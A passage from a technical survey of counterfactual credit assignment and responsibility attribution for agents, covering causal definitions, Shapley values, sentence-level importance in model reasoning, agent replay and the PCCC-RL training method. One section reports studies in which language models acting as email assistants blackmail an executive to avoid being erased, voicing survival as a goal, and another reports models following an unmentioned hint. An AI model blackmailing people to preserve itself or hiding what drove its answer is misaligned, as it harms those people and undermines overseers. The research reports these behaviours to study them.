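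In the database task, an agent that skips the backup and knows only the probabilities can expect a failure 18% of the time. Skipping would be fully responsible for each of those failures, so its degree of blame is 0.18. This equals the difference between the action values of making and skipping the backup.

### When later choices depend on earlier ones

Agents respond to each other, unlike the rocks in the bottle example. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this creates problems for both the but-for test and Halpern's definition.

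In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim survives if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim by choosing differently.

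The but-for test gives the right answer here but a strange one in another case. An assassin poisons the victim's water and would have tried again later if the water had still been clean. Saving the victim requires preventing both attempts. The but-for cause therefore consists of poisoning the water the first time and *not* poisoning it the second time.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a smallest set of action changes that would have prevented the outcome, meaning that no part of the set would have been enough. They then divide the set according to what each agent knew when it acted:

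- An action belongs to the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed run as in the actual one.
- An action belongs to the background conditions, which they call the contingency, only if the agent's information would have been different.

In the repeated poisoning, the first act is the cause. Without it, the assassin would have found clean water at the second opportunity, so preventing the second attempt is a background condition. In the bodyguard case, changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim. Any set of actions that also includes the bodyguard's is larger than necessary, so only the assassin's action is a cause.

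They tested how often the definitions differ in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, two teams of two players bid cards for a prize card, and the team with the higher total wins it. They looked for the causes of a draw or loss in 50 games at each of five deck sizes. In a six-round game, a team's two players make 12 decisions. In at least half of these games, Halpern's definition wrongly counted two or more of the 12 as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. Correcting this kind of error and the bodyguard kind changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility by 50% to 112% in the worst cases, depending on how the degrees were calculated.

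The outcome of even a short game can have many explanations. One five-round game ended in a draw, and 19 different minimal sets of changes would each have turned it into a win. When Triantafyllou and colleagues took more details of these sets into account, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other. Who is most responsible therefore depends on how we weigh the explanations as well as on how we define a cause.

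Triantafyllou and colleagues also changed how background conditions affect responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an assassin who would have tried again after failing has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because saving the victim takes two changes, while an assassin who would have given up has a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count an agent's own background actions, so both assassins have a degree of 1 and planning a second attempt doesn't reduce responsibility.

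Finding every cause soon becomes impractical as runs get longer. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use a tree search that concentrates on promising sets of changes. If the noise is unknown, they draw many samples of noise that fit the run and average the degrees of responsibility across the samples. In three card games, the search almost always did better than the alternatives they tried. But when little about the noise could be inferred from the run, the averages could be far from the correct degrees even with unlimited computing time.

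### Effects carried by agents and by the environment

An action can affect the outcome by changing the situation directly or by changing what agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) separates these two effects. In one simulation, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but the patient would have had an 82% chance of recovery if the clinician had overridden the recommendation at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

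To divide this effect, they consider an artificial run between the actual one and the counterfactual one. The treatment at step 10 stays as it was, but from then on the AI system and the clinician act as they would have acted after the override. With success counted as 1 and failure as 0, the three results are:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 |
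| Original | As after the override | 0.374 |
| Override | As after the override | 0.82 |

The later actions account for the increase from 0 to 0.374, or 45.6% of the effect. The patient's physical response accounts for the remaining 0.446, or 54.4%.

The parts always add up to the total effect, but their sizes depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a patient recovers only if both the treatment and the later actions change. Changing the later actions first does nothing on its own, so the whole effect is attributed to the environment. If the analyst changed the treatment first, the whole effect would be attributed to the agents.

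Dividing the agents' part between the AI system and the clinician raises a similar problem, because the effects carried by each may not add up to their joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the expected result of a failed treatment by at least 0.8, and found that the separate effects could differ from the joint effect by up to 95%. They made the parts add up by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

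The results again rely on an assumption about the noise, here a form of monotonicity that can fit any observed behavior but restricts the possible counterfactuals.

### The Shapley value of a step

The Shapley value can divide responsibility for a failure among the steps of one run as well as among agents. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. The method holds some steps at the actions the agent actually took, while the agent redraws its actions at all the others. This gives v(C), the probability of failure when C is the set of held steps. A step's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to C raises v, taken over every order in which the steps can be added one at a time, starting with none.

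For the failed database run, the editor never changes the probability, so its value is 0. The other two steps give four combinations:

| Steps held at their actual actions | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| Skipping the backup | 0.18 |
| Running script Y | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Skipping the backup adds 0.09 to the risk if we hold that choice fixed first and 0.25 if we hold it fixed after script Y, for an average of 0.17. Running script Y adds 0.16 if we hold it fixed first and 0.32 if we hold it fixed second, for an average of 0.24. The two averages sum to 0.41, which is the increase in risk from 0.09 at the start to 0.50 after the agent's choices.

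The advantages of the same two actions, −0.09 and −0.32, also account for this 0.41. They follow the order in which the agent acted, so all of the extra risk from having no backup is assigned to script Y. The Shapley value splits that extra risk equally between the two actions. It also avoids the double counting of the but-for test, under which each decision can be fully responsible for the same failure. Computing it exactly requires evaluating every combination of decisions. The number of combinations doubles with every step and passes one million at 20 steps, so longer runs require sampling.

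These values describe the risk that the agent's choices created, so they would be the same if script Y had happened to work. To explain the actual failure, we can also hold the chance outcomes fixed, but then the values depend on how the scripts' failures are related. If script X fails only where script Y does, the values are 0.34 for skipping the backup and 0.48 for running script Y. If the scripts never fail on the same change, they are 0.30 and 0.60.

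Holding a later action fixed while an earlier one changes also brings back the bodyguard problem. Suppose the bodyguard chooses a drink by coin flip and the assassin always reacts. The victim dies whatever the bodyguard does, so the probability of death is 1 when both choices are free. If we hold the poison in the wine and let the bodyguard choose again, that probability falls to 0.5, because the antidote may now be in the wine. The bodyguard's Shapley value for the death is therefore 0.25, and the assassin's is −0.25. The database values avoid this distortion because the agent chooses between the scripts the same way whether or not it has made a backup.

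## Which sentences matter in a language model's reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a sequence of decisions, because each piece of it can affect everything after it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's reasoning in terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. The return is either 1 or 0. Giving 1 for a correct final answer shows which steps help solve the problem, while giving 1 for the same answer as in the original run shows which steps led the model to that answer, right or wrong.

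Written reasoning is easier to analyze than most tasks. The text is the complete state, so an analyst can return to any step by giving the model the same text again. An agent that uses tools also changes things outside the text, which makes replays harder. In written reasoning, the current text and the text added to it fully determine the next state, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The advantage of a piece of text is then the expected return after it minus the expected return before it.

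An analyst still has to decide how much text counts as one step. If one word raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% and a later word lowers it back to 50%, both words matter, but a sentence containing them has an advantage of zero. Similarly, a paragraph that contains a mistake and its correction can look unimportant. The size of the step also determines which alternatives are compared, since replacing a sentence can mean pursuing a different idea, while replacing a token only means choosing a different word.

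Some earlier work studied individual tokens. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes how Bigelow and colleagues restarted a model at every token to find "forking tokens", where the distribution of outcomes shifts abruptly. The developers of the Phi-4 model searched for "pivotal tokens", where the chance of success jumps, and used them as training data. Bigelow and colleagues later showed that much of the apparent change from token to token is sampling noise.

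### Three ways to measure a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used sentences as the unit of analysis in *Thought Anchors* because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They tested the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 1,000 mathematics problems and picked ten difficult ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analyzed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, for a total of 20 reasoning traces averaging 144 sentences.

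To measure **forced-answer importance**, the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and added the opening words of a final answer, so that it had to answer immediately. They repeated this 100 times at each position and compared the answers from before and after each sentence. This method can miss the importance of a good plan, because a model that has to answer right after stating the plan hasn't yet done the calculations.

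**Resampling importance** avoids this problem by letting the model finish. One set of 100 rollouts keeps the sentence and continues from there. Another set starts just before the sentence, so the model writes a new one in its place, which may repeat the original. The measure compares the final answers in the two sets.

If the model usually writes the same thing again, the comparison reveals little about what would happen without the sentence. **Counterfactual importance** therefore keeps only the replacements with a different meaning:

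importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)].

Here Sᵢ is the original sentence and Tᵢ is its replacement. A is the final answer when the model keeps Sᵢ, and A′ is the final answer when it writes Tᵢ instead. The symbol ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the distributional advantage, but here it compares final answers instead of returns and averages over the answers given without Sᵢ. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if some answer occurs without Sᵢ but never with it. The infinite case can easily happen in 100 rollouts, so an analyst has to give unseen answers a small probability.

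To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. This measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and is 1 for identical sentences. They counted a replacement as different from the original if their similarity was below 0.8, the median for all such pairs. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, although the share varies from sentence to sentence.

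In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It wrote that each of the five digits takes four bits, which led toward the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Accuracy across rollouts fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. Forced answers didn't show this turning point because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

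Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13. Two led to the correct answer, and one of those proposed the same idea as sentence 13, converting to decimal first. Counting it as an alternative would make sentence 13 look less important.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used another language model to sort the sentences into eight types. Sentences that stated a plan, or that expressed doubt and reconsidered earlier steps, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance. A calculation changes the answer the model would give at that moment, but an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost inevitable. The results were similar for a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems.

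The model's success on these problems was uncertain. If a model solves a problem in every rollout, no sentence has a measurable effect on whether it succeeds, even if some sentences contain steps that a correct solution requires.

The method takes a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average trace needs up to 14,400 rollouts. The rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as the rollouts that replace the next, so each position needs only one set. If each rollout is about as long as the rest of the original run from the same point, 14,400 rollouts produce about 30 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues analyzed only the sentences before the model settled on an answer, which they defined as giving the same answer in more than 98% of rollouts. Resampling at every token instead of every sentence would take about 29 times as many rollouts.

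They also tried measures that needed less computation, based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Some parts of the network, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. They also blocked all attention to a sentence and recorded how the model's predictions changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, rising to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart.

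These correlations are weak. At 0.2, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The measures also give different results for sentences that check earlier work, which receive a lot of attention but have low counterfactual importance. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the attention-blocking scores with the logical links between steps in the text. The scores did not predict these links significantly better than assuming that each step depends on the steps nearest to it.

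### Ideas that come back

A model that loses a sentence may write the same idea a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its resilience:

1. Restart the model at the original sentence and let it write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
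3. If the two are similar enough to count as the same idea, restart the model at that sentence and repeat.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or after a maximum number of attempts. The resilience is the number of restarts the idea survived.

The paper then measures the effect of replacing a sentence and keeping its idea out of the rest of the run. This measure, "counterfactual++" importance, uses the same divergence as before but includes only rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the original.

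Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues devised to test for harmful behavior. In the scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that an executive is about to erase it and that the executive is having an affair. Macar and colleagues took 20 runs that led to blackmail from each of four models and resampled each run 100 times at every sentence.

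Statements such as "My primary goal is survival," which appeared in some of the reasoning, were the easiest type of sentence to remove, disappearing after about one to four restarts. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift from an even split to about 54–46. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, although the ordinary counterfactual measure had shown little difference between the types.

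Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no role, because a model's text may not reflect its internal processing. The model can also still read the emails about its deletion when the sentence is removed. The experiment therefore tests whether *stating* the motive matters, and an unstated motive could still affect the model's decision.

### Influence spread over many sentences

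Sometimes no single sentence has a large effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favoring a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a professor. They selected 40 cases in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the opening sentences of its earlier reasoning and let it continue. The more of that reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

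Du and colleagues left a similar hint in the prompt while they measured the effect of each step. They used 100 questions about whether the writer of an anecdote was in the wrong. At least one step clearly changed the chance of reaching the final answer in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with one, because the hint had often settled the answer before the reasoning began. The same text can therefore carry much of the hint's influence after the hint is removed, even if it has almost no effect while the hint is present.

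Macar and colleagues also tried a less compute-intensive design on a model that screened résumés. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, ran only one rollout from each sentence, and pooled the results for similar sentences. This design estimates the average effect of a kind of sentence, but not its effect in a particular trace. A statement that the answer was no preceded a rejection 99% of the time, yet it had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

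### Text the model would not have written

Researchers have often tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, because the model would be unlikely to write that sentence there. To make an on-policy edit, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose one with the meaning they wanted, such as doubt about the current plan.

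In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, off-policy edits had little effect on the final decision, whether the sentences were handwritten, written by other models or taken from the same model's other runs. On-policy edits had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior.

The immediate effects were less clear. Macar and colleagues also classified how the text just after each insertion responded to it:

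| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In mathematics, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than it ignored its own. So the finding that handwritten edits understate the effect of reasoning applies to the two decision-making scenarios and may not hold elsewhere.

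The handwritten and on-policy sentences also differed in content. One handwritten example expresses general uncertainty and could appear almost anywhere, while an on-policy example objects more specifically, calling the idea just before it speculative. Part of the difference may come from the on-policy sentences fitting their context better.

On-policy edits are better for explaining what a model did, because they compare what it did with other things it might have done. But a supervisor who plans to insert warnings into a model's reasoning needs to know the effect of inserted text. If the model ignores handwritten warnings, an on-policy test would make the plan look more effective than it is.

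### What the filters leave out

Counterfactual importance discards replacements that resemble the original, which changes the reference actions. Du and colleagues derive the effect of this change on the advantage. If the model takes step a in state s with probability π(a|s), then comparing that step only with the alternatives gives

A(s, a) / (1 − π(a|s)).

In the database task, an agent without a backup runs script X with probability 0.8, which has an advantage of 0.08. Dividing this by 0.2, the probability that the agent runs the other script, gives 0.4, the full difference between the two scripts. Excluding the original action therefore shows how much a choice matters even when the agent usually makes it the same way, as long as it sometimes chooses differently.

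Resampling importance has no filter, so the replacements can include copies of the original sentence. These copies make the two sets of answers more alike, which lowers both the true divergence and the advantage. The formula therefore implies that resampling importance underestimates the importance of sentences the model tends to repeat, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest it may overestimate it.

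The filter also makes the estimate noisier. If 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea, only five rollouts are left for the comparison. When a sentence has no effect and two answers are equally likely, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts, but more than 0.1 between a set of five and a set of 100. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements.

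Sentences with similar wording can also differ in meaning. Two calculations that differ by one digit may have nearly identical embeddings, even though only one is correct. The filter would then discard the replacement that changes the answer, which could make calculations look less important than they are.

Counterfactual++ importance is harder to interpret because its filter depends on what happens after the decision. Suppose that 90% of rollouts succeed with a certain sentence. When the model replaces it, there are two possibilities:

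| After the replacement | Share of rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The idea returns | 60% | 90% |
| The idea never returns | 40% | 50% |

Overall, 74% of these rollouts succeed, so replacing the sentence lowers the success rate by 16 percentage points. Counting only the rollouts in which the idea never returns, the drop is 40 points. Keeping the idea out of every rollout could lower the success rate by anywhere from 10 to 70 points, depending on how the rollouts in which it returned would have ended without it, so neither figure measures that effect.

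Selection can even make an irrelevant sentence seem to improve accuracy. An idea has fewer chances to return in a short run, so runs without the idea will tend to be short, and short runs may also be wrong more often.

Restarting a run whenever the idea returns reduces this bias, because the run stays in the sample and continues without the idea. Runs in which the idea returns after every restart still drop out. Macar and colleagues used their resilience procedure to find rollouts without the idea, so their results may be less biased than this example suggests.

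### Later tests

Du and colleagues criticize the use of divergence because it counts any change in the answers, including changes among wrong ones. Suppose a sentence changes the probabilities of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, while the probability of the correct answer stays at 50%. The divergence is 0.42, about the same as if the sentence had raised the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 88%.

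They measured advantage instead, using small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and treating each paragraph as a step. When their smallest model used its extended reasoning mode and answered correctly, calculations and expressions of doubt were important more often than other types of step. This agrees with Bogdan and colleagues about doubt, but not about calculations. The similarity filter may partly explain the disagreement, although the models, units and measures also differed.

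A sentence's type is also a poor guide to its importance. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake. The chance of reaching its final answer didn't change after the first, which was about the problem setup, but rose from about 52% to 94% after the second, which was about the coordinates of a particular point.

Ranking individual steps takes more rollouts than most studies use. Du and colleagues calculate that with 50 rollouts before a step and 50 after it, an analyst can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more in the worst case. With 100 of each, the threshold is about 20 points. When they split their rollouts in half and tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% of the steps that stood out in one half also stood out in the other.

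They got more stable results by assuming that the chance of reaching the answer stays constant between a few sudden jumps, which let them combine rollouts from neighboring steps. With this method, 97% to 99% of the important steps in one half were also important in the other. The assumption can fail when the chance changes gradually. In simulations where the chance rose steadily over five steps, the method credited a single step 81% of the time.

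Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, returned to reading the model's answer after each step. They found that models often go from shifting guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance.

Token limits can also make a step seem more important than it is. If each rollout may add only 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the chance of success can jump after a step simply because the remaining work now fits within the limit. Bulut therefore compared continuing a partial solution with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Across 178 pairings of a problem with one of two small models, only one partial solution met Bulut's criteria for having value that a fresh start couldn't match. Bulut also examined 13 long partial solutions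 that usually led to success. Continuing did better in all nine comparisons where the token totals matched exactly, but in 11 of the 13 cases a fresh start with enough tokens also succeeded at least 75% of the time, which suggests that the earlier reasoning had mostly saved tokens.

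## Replaying a tool-using agent from a saved step

When an agent edits files, starts programs or changes databases, replaying a step requires restoring their earlier state as well as giving the model the same text again. If the agent deletes a table and the analyst rewinds only the conversation, the model will continue as though the table still existed. The deletion then affects the new branch too, so the comparison between the two actions is wrong.

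A replay has to restore everything that can affect the rest of the run:

| What to restore | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Message history, instructions and list of tools | The agent decides on the basis of different information |
| Files and databases | The new branch inherits changes from the old one |
| Running programs | A Python session keeps variables from the old branch, or loses the ones it needs |
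| Hidden tool state, such as counters and the version of a search index | The same call returns a different result |
| Remaining turns and tool calls | One branch has more time to finish than the other |
| State of the random-number generators | The analyst can't repeat the original run exactly |

The random number state in the last row is needed only to repeat a run exactly. To estimate an average over rollouts, the analyst restores everything else and draws new random numbers for each rollout, because restoring that state would give every rollout the same ones.

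Files and running programs have to go back to the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that restoring only the files leaves a running program with file contents in memory that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since the saved step.

Dong and colleagues also measured how long it takes to restore an earlier state for agents that fix software bugs. Copying back the original files and re-running every earlier command took 14 seconds on average. Two systems that save a whole virtual machine took 0.4 and 0.6 seconds to restore it, and about a second to save it. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the last save and restores a state in about 2 milliseconds, so almost all the time in a replay is spent running the agent again.

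None of this restores state outside the machine. When *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with limited permissions, restores a checkpoint, it keeps its record of the agent's outside effects and leaves outside services in their current state. Some agent frameworks restore even less. Dong and colleagues point out that LangGraph saves the agent's logical state but can't undo the effects of commands the agent has already run.

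### When the same request gets a different answer

Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical text. Hosted models often produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in that number as the main reason hosted models' output varies.

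Reusing stored calculations can also change the output when an analyst replays a saved step. A server often saves its calculations for the beginning of a text and reuses them when it receives the same beginning again, which is likely during a replay. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that this can happen even when the server handles one request at a time. With reuse turned off, the outputs repeated token for token.

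These numerical differences are small. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), they hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. They are therefore most likely to change the text where no token was close to certain, and these places may especially interest an analyst.

People who run their own models can remove much of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that gives repeatable output and accepts a separate random seed for each request, with an average slowdown of 34%. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the speed tests ran without reusing stored calculations, so the slowdown for replays that do reuse them is unclear.

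Customers of a hosted service have fewer options. OpenAI provides a seed and a "fingerprint" that helps customers track changes to its system, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that the company warns that identical requests can still return different outputs. Some reasoning models don't allow a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting, but the setting has no effect. Two identical requests to that model returned the same correct answer with different derivations.

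### Live websites and irreversible actions

Web pages can change between runs even when the random seed is fixed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list several substitutes for live tools, including snapshots, recorded outputs and simulated services. Recorded outputs work well for repeating the original run but are less useful for testing a different action, because the recording won't contain the results of a new search. A website snapshot can handle new requests, but only for pages it contains. A simulated service can respond to any request, though its responses may differ from the real service's.

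Only the last of these options works for irreversible actions. For example, an analyst can't unsend an email to a customer and see how the same customer responds to a different one. The analyst can replay the step with a simulated customer, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Exact repetition is often unnecessary, though. If both branches are equally exposed to random variation in the model or its tools, the variation only adds noise, which more rollouts reduce. A change that affects the branches differently biases the comparison, and more rollouts don't remove that bias. For example, the company may update the model after the analyst has finished the first branch. Running the two branches side by side makes it less likely that an update affects only one of them.

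*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* bounds the error caused by restoring a saved step imperfectly. Suppose the final score lies between 0 and 1, and imperfect restoration changes the probability of any set of continuations by at most δ in each branch. The measured difference between the two actions is then wrong by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, a true difference of 0.08 could be measured as −0.02, so a small restoration error can reverse the sign of a small effect.

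### Credit from a pair of replays

In that paper, Meng and colleagues develop a training method called PCCC-RL, for "prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit". Their agent answers questions by searching a set of passages, reading them, checking claims against them and submitting an answer. The score is 1 if the answer is correct and the agent cites the complete supporting evidence, and 0 otherwise.

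They define the credit for action a in situation s as

Δ(s, a) = q(s, a) − b(s).

Here q(s, a) is the action value, and b(s) is the expected score after an alternative action. A separate rule draws the alternative using only the information the agent had before it chose its action. The same fixed version of the agent finishes the task after either action. If the rule drew alternatives from the agent's own policy, b(s) would be the state value and the credit would be the advantage.

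To measure the credit for a chosen action, researchers restore the saved state twice, take that action in one branch and the alternative in the other, and let the agent finish both. The score difference D is 1 if only the chosen action leads to success, −1 if only the alternative does, and 0 if both branches succeed or both fail. The credit is the average of D over many pairs of branches. The two branches in a pair share random numbers where possible to reduce noise.

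Meng and colleagues checked 39,936 restorations by comparing both the saved fields, byte by byte, and the result of the next action. They found no mismatches. Their tools make exact restoration unusually easy because the agent searches a fixed set of passages on a local server. Live services would be much harder to restore.

### Correcting predictions with occasional replays

Replaying every decision would be expensive, so PCCC-RL predicts the credit of every action and replays only a random subset. If d is the prediction and p is the probability of a replay, the estimate is

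Δ̂ = d + (S/p)(D − d),

where S is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 if it doesn't. An action without a replay keeps its prediction. An action with a replay receives the observed prediction error, divided by the probability that anyone would have checked it.

This division makes the estimate correct on average. For a given D, the estimate is d + (D − d)/p with probability p, and d the rest of the time. The average over the random selection is

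p[d + (D − d)/p] + (1 − p)d = D.

D averages to Δ, so the estimate does too, however bad the prediction is. This holds only if the prediction is fixed before the replay results are known and the p in the formula is the probability that was actually used.

The variance takes one more calculation. Because d is fixed, only the term S(D − d)/p varies. Its average square is [σ² + (Δ − d)²]/p, where σ² is the variance of D, and the square of its average is (Δ − d)². Subtracting the second from the first gives

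Var(Δ̂) = σ²/p + (1/p − 1)(Δ − d)².

A better prediction shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, because the first comes from luck in the two branches.

The database task shows how large the corrections can become. Suppose the agent has no backup and runs script X, and a coin flip chooses the alternative script. The success rates are 0.9 and 0.7, so the true credit is 0.2. The predictor gives 0.1, and the probability of a replay is 5%, the lowest that PCCC-RL normally allows. If the two branches have independent luck, the possible results are:

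| Result | Probability | Estimated credit |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 95% | 0.1 |
| Replay: only script X succeeds | 1.35% | 0.1 + 0.9/0.05 = 18.1 |
| Replay: both succeed or both fail | 3.3% | 0.1 − 0.1/0.05 = −1.9 |
| Replay: only the alternative succeeds | 0.35% | 0.1 − 1.1/0.05 = −21.9 |

The estimates average exactly 0.2, but only the uncorrected prediction is close to that. An estimate of 18.1 is impossible as a credit, which must lie between −1 and 1. It is so large because it also represents the 19 out of 20 cases in which nobody would have checked.

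The variance is 6.19, and a perfect prediction would lower it only to 6. Replaying the decision every time would lower it to 0.30, so almost all the noise comes from replaying it rarely. Bringing the standard error down to 0.1 would take about 620 such estimates.

Limiting the corrections would reduce the noise but introduce a systematic error. If the analyst divided by 0.1 instead of the true 0.05, the largest estimate would fall from 18.1 to 9.1, but the average would be 0.15 instead of 0.2.

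Meng and colleagues found similarly extreme values in a set of 16,000 decisions. Correction raised the variance of the credits from 0.027 to 1.9, and the most influential 1% of decisions then supplied 26% of the total size of the training signal. In a separate stress test, 4 of 32 training runs became unstable. No runs became unstable when the lowest replay probability was 20%, but that setting also had twice the replay budget.

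### Why the alternative must not depend on the choice

Suppose we compare each script the agent might choose with a modified version of it. Script X succeeds 90% of the time and its modified version 95%, so X receives a credit of 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. Script Y succeeds 50% of the time and its modified version 40%, so Y receives 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. Both comparisons are accurate, but an agent trained on these credits would learn to prefer Y, which fails five times as often as X. If the alternative in both cases is instead a coin flip between X and Y, which succeeds 70% of the time, X receives +0.2 and Y receives −0.2.

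The general reason is that training multiplies each action's credit by the direction that makes the action more likely, ∇log π(a|s). If the reference b(s) is the same for every action, its average contribution to the update is

b(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting b(s) therefore doesn't change the average direction of training. If the reference depends on the action, it can't come outside the sum, and its contribution generally doesn't cancel. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, letting the alternative depend on the action lowered the score on MuSiQue, one of their two main tests, by 1.5 points.

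This restriction applies to training, not to every measure of importance. The counterfactual importance of a sentence excludes, by design, replacements that resemble the original, so its reference depends on the choice. That is a reasonable way to describe how much the choice mattered, but the result can't simply replace the advantage in training.

### How well the correction worked

Meng and colleagues tested the accuracy of their estimates on 2,000 artificial decision points. Each had only 27 possible sequences of later actions, so they could calculate the true credit exactly. They repeated the random selection of replays 256 times at each point and averaged the estimates.

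| Method | Error in average credit | Error in training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 0.116 | 0.098 |
| Correction, replays spread evenly | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Correction, replays allocated by PCCC-RL | 0.067 | 0.068 |

The first column is a root-mean-square error, and the second is a squared error relative to the size of the true signal. Even spreading does slightly better on the first, while PCCC-RL's allocation does about 7% better on the second, which it is designed to reduce.

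The error of 0.067 comes from averaging 256 independent corrected estimates, which shrinks their random error by a factor of 16, so a single estimate is typically off by about 1.1. The improvement from 0.116 to 0.067 therefore doesn't mean that one corrected estimate is more accurate than the prediction. The correction is useful in training because random errors partly cancel across many decisions, while systematic errors in the prediction can add up. It is a poor way to tell whether one particular decision mattered, unless the analyst replays that decision many times.

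A variant without the correction for prediction error was biased but had the lowest error in the second measure, 0.056. However, it scored 1.7 points lower than PCCC-RL on MuSiQue after a full training run.

The main tests used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require connecting facts from several passages. PCCC-RL's joint exact match, the share of questions with both a correct answer and complete evidence, averaged 56.71% on HotpotQA and 36.82% on MuSiQue over eight training runs. A baseline with the same access to replays scored 4.19 and 3.86 points lower. It trained a model to predict the replay results and used the predictions without correction.

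The correction may not account for the whole gain, because the agents collect different data once the two methods have updated them differently. When Meng and colleagues gave both methods identical data for a single update, PCCC-RL's lead was only 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and both confidence intervals included zero.

The method also depends on accurate scoring. When 20% of the scores used in training were wrong, its lead on MuSiQue almost disappeared (30.21% against 30.09%). The random correction removes errors in the prediction, but if the replay results are wrong, it moves the estimates toward the wrong values.

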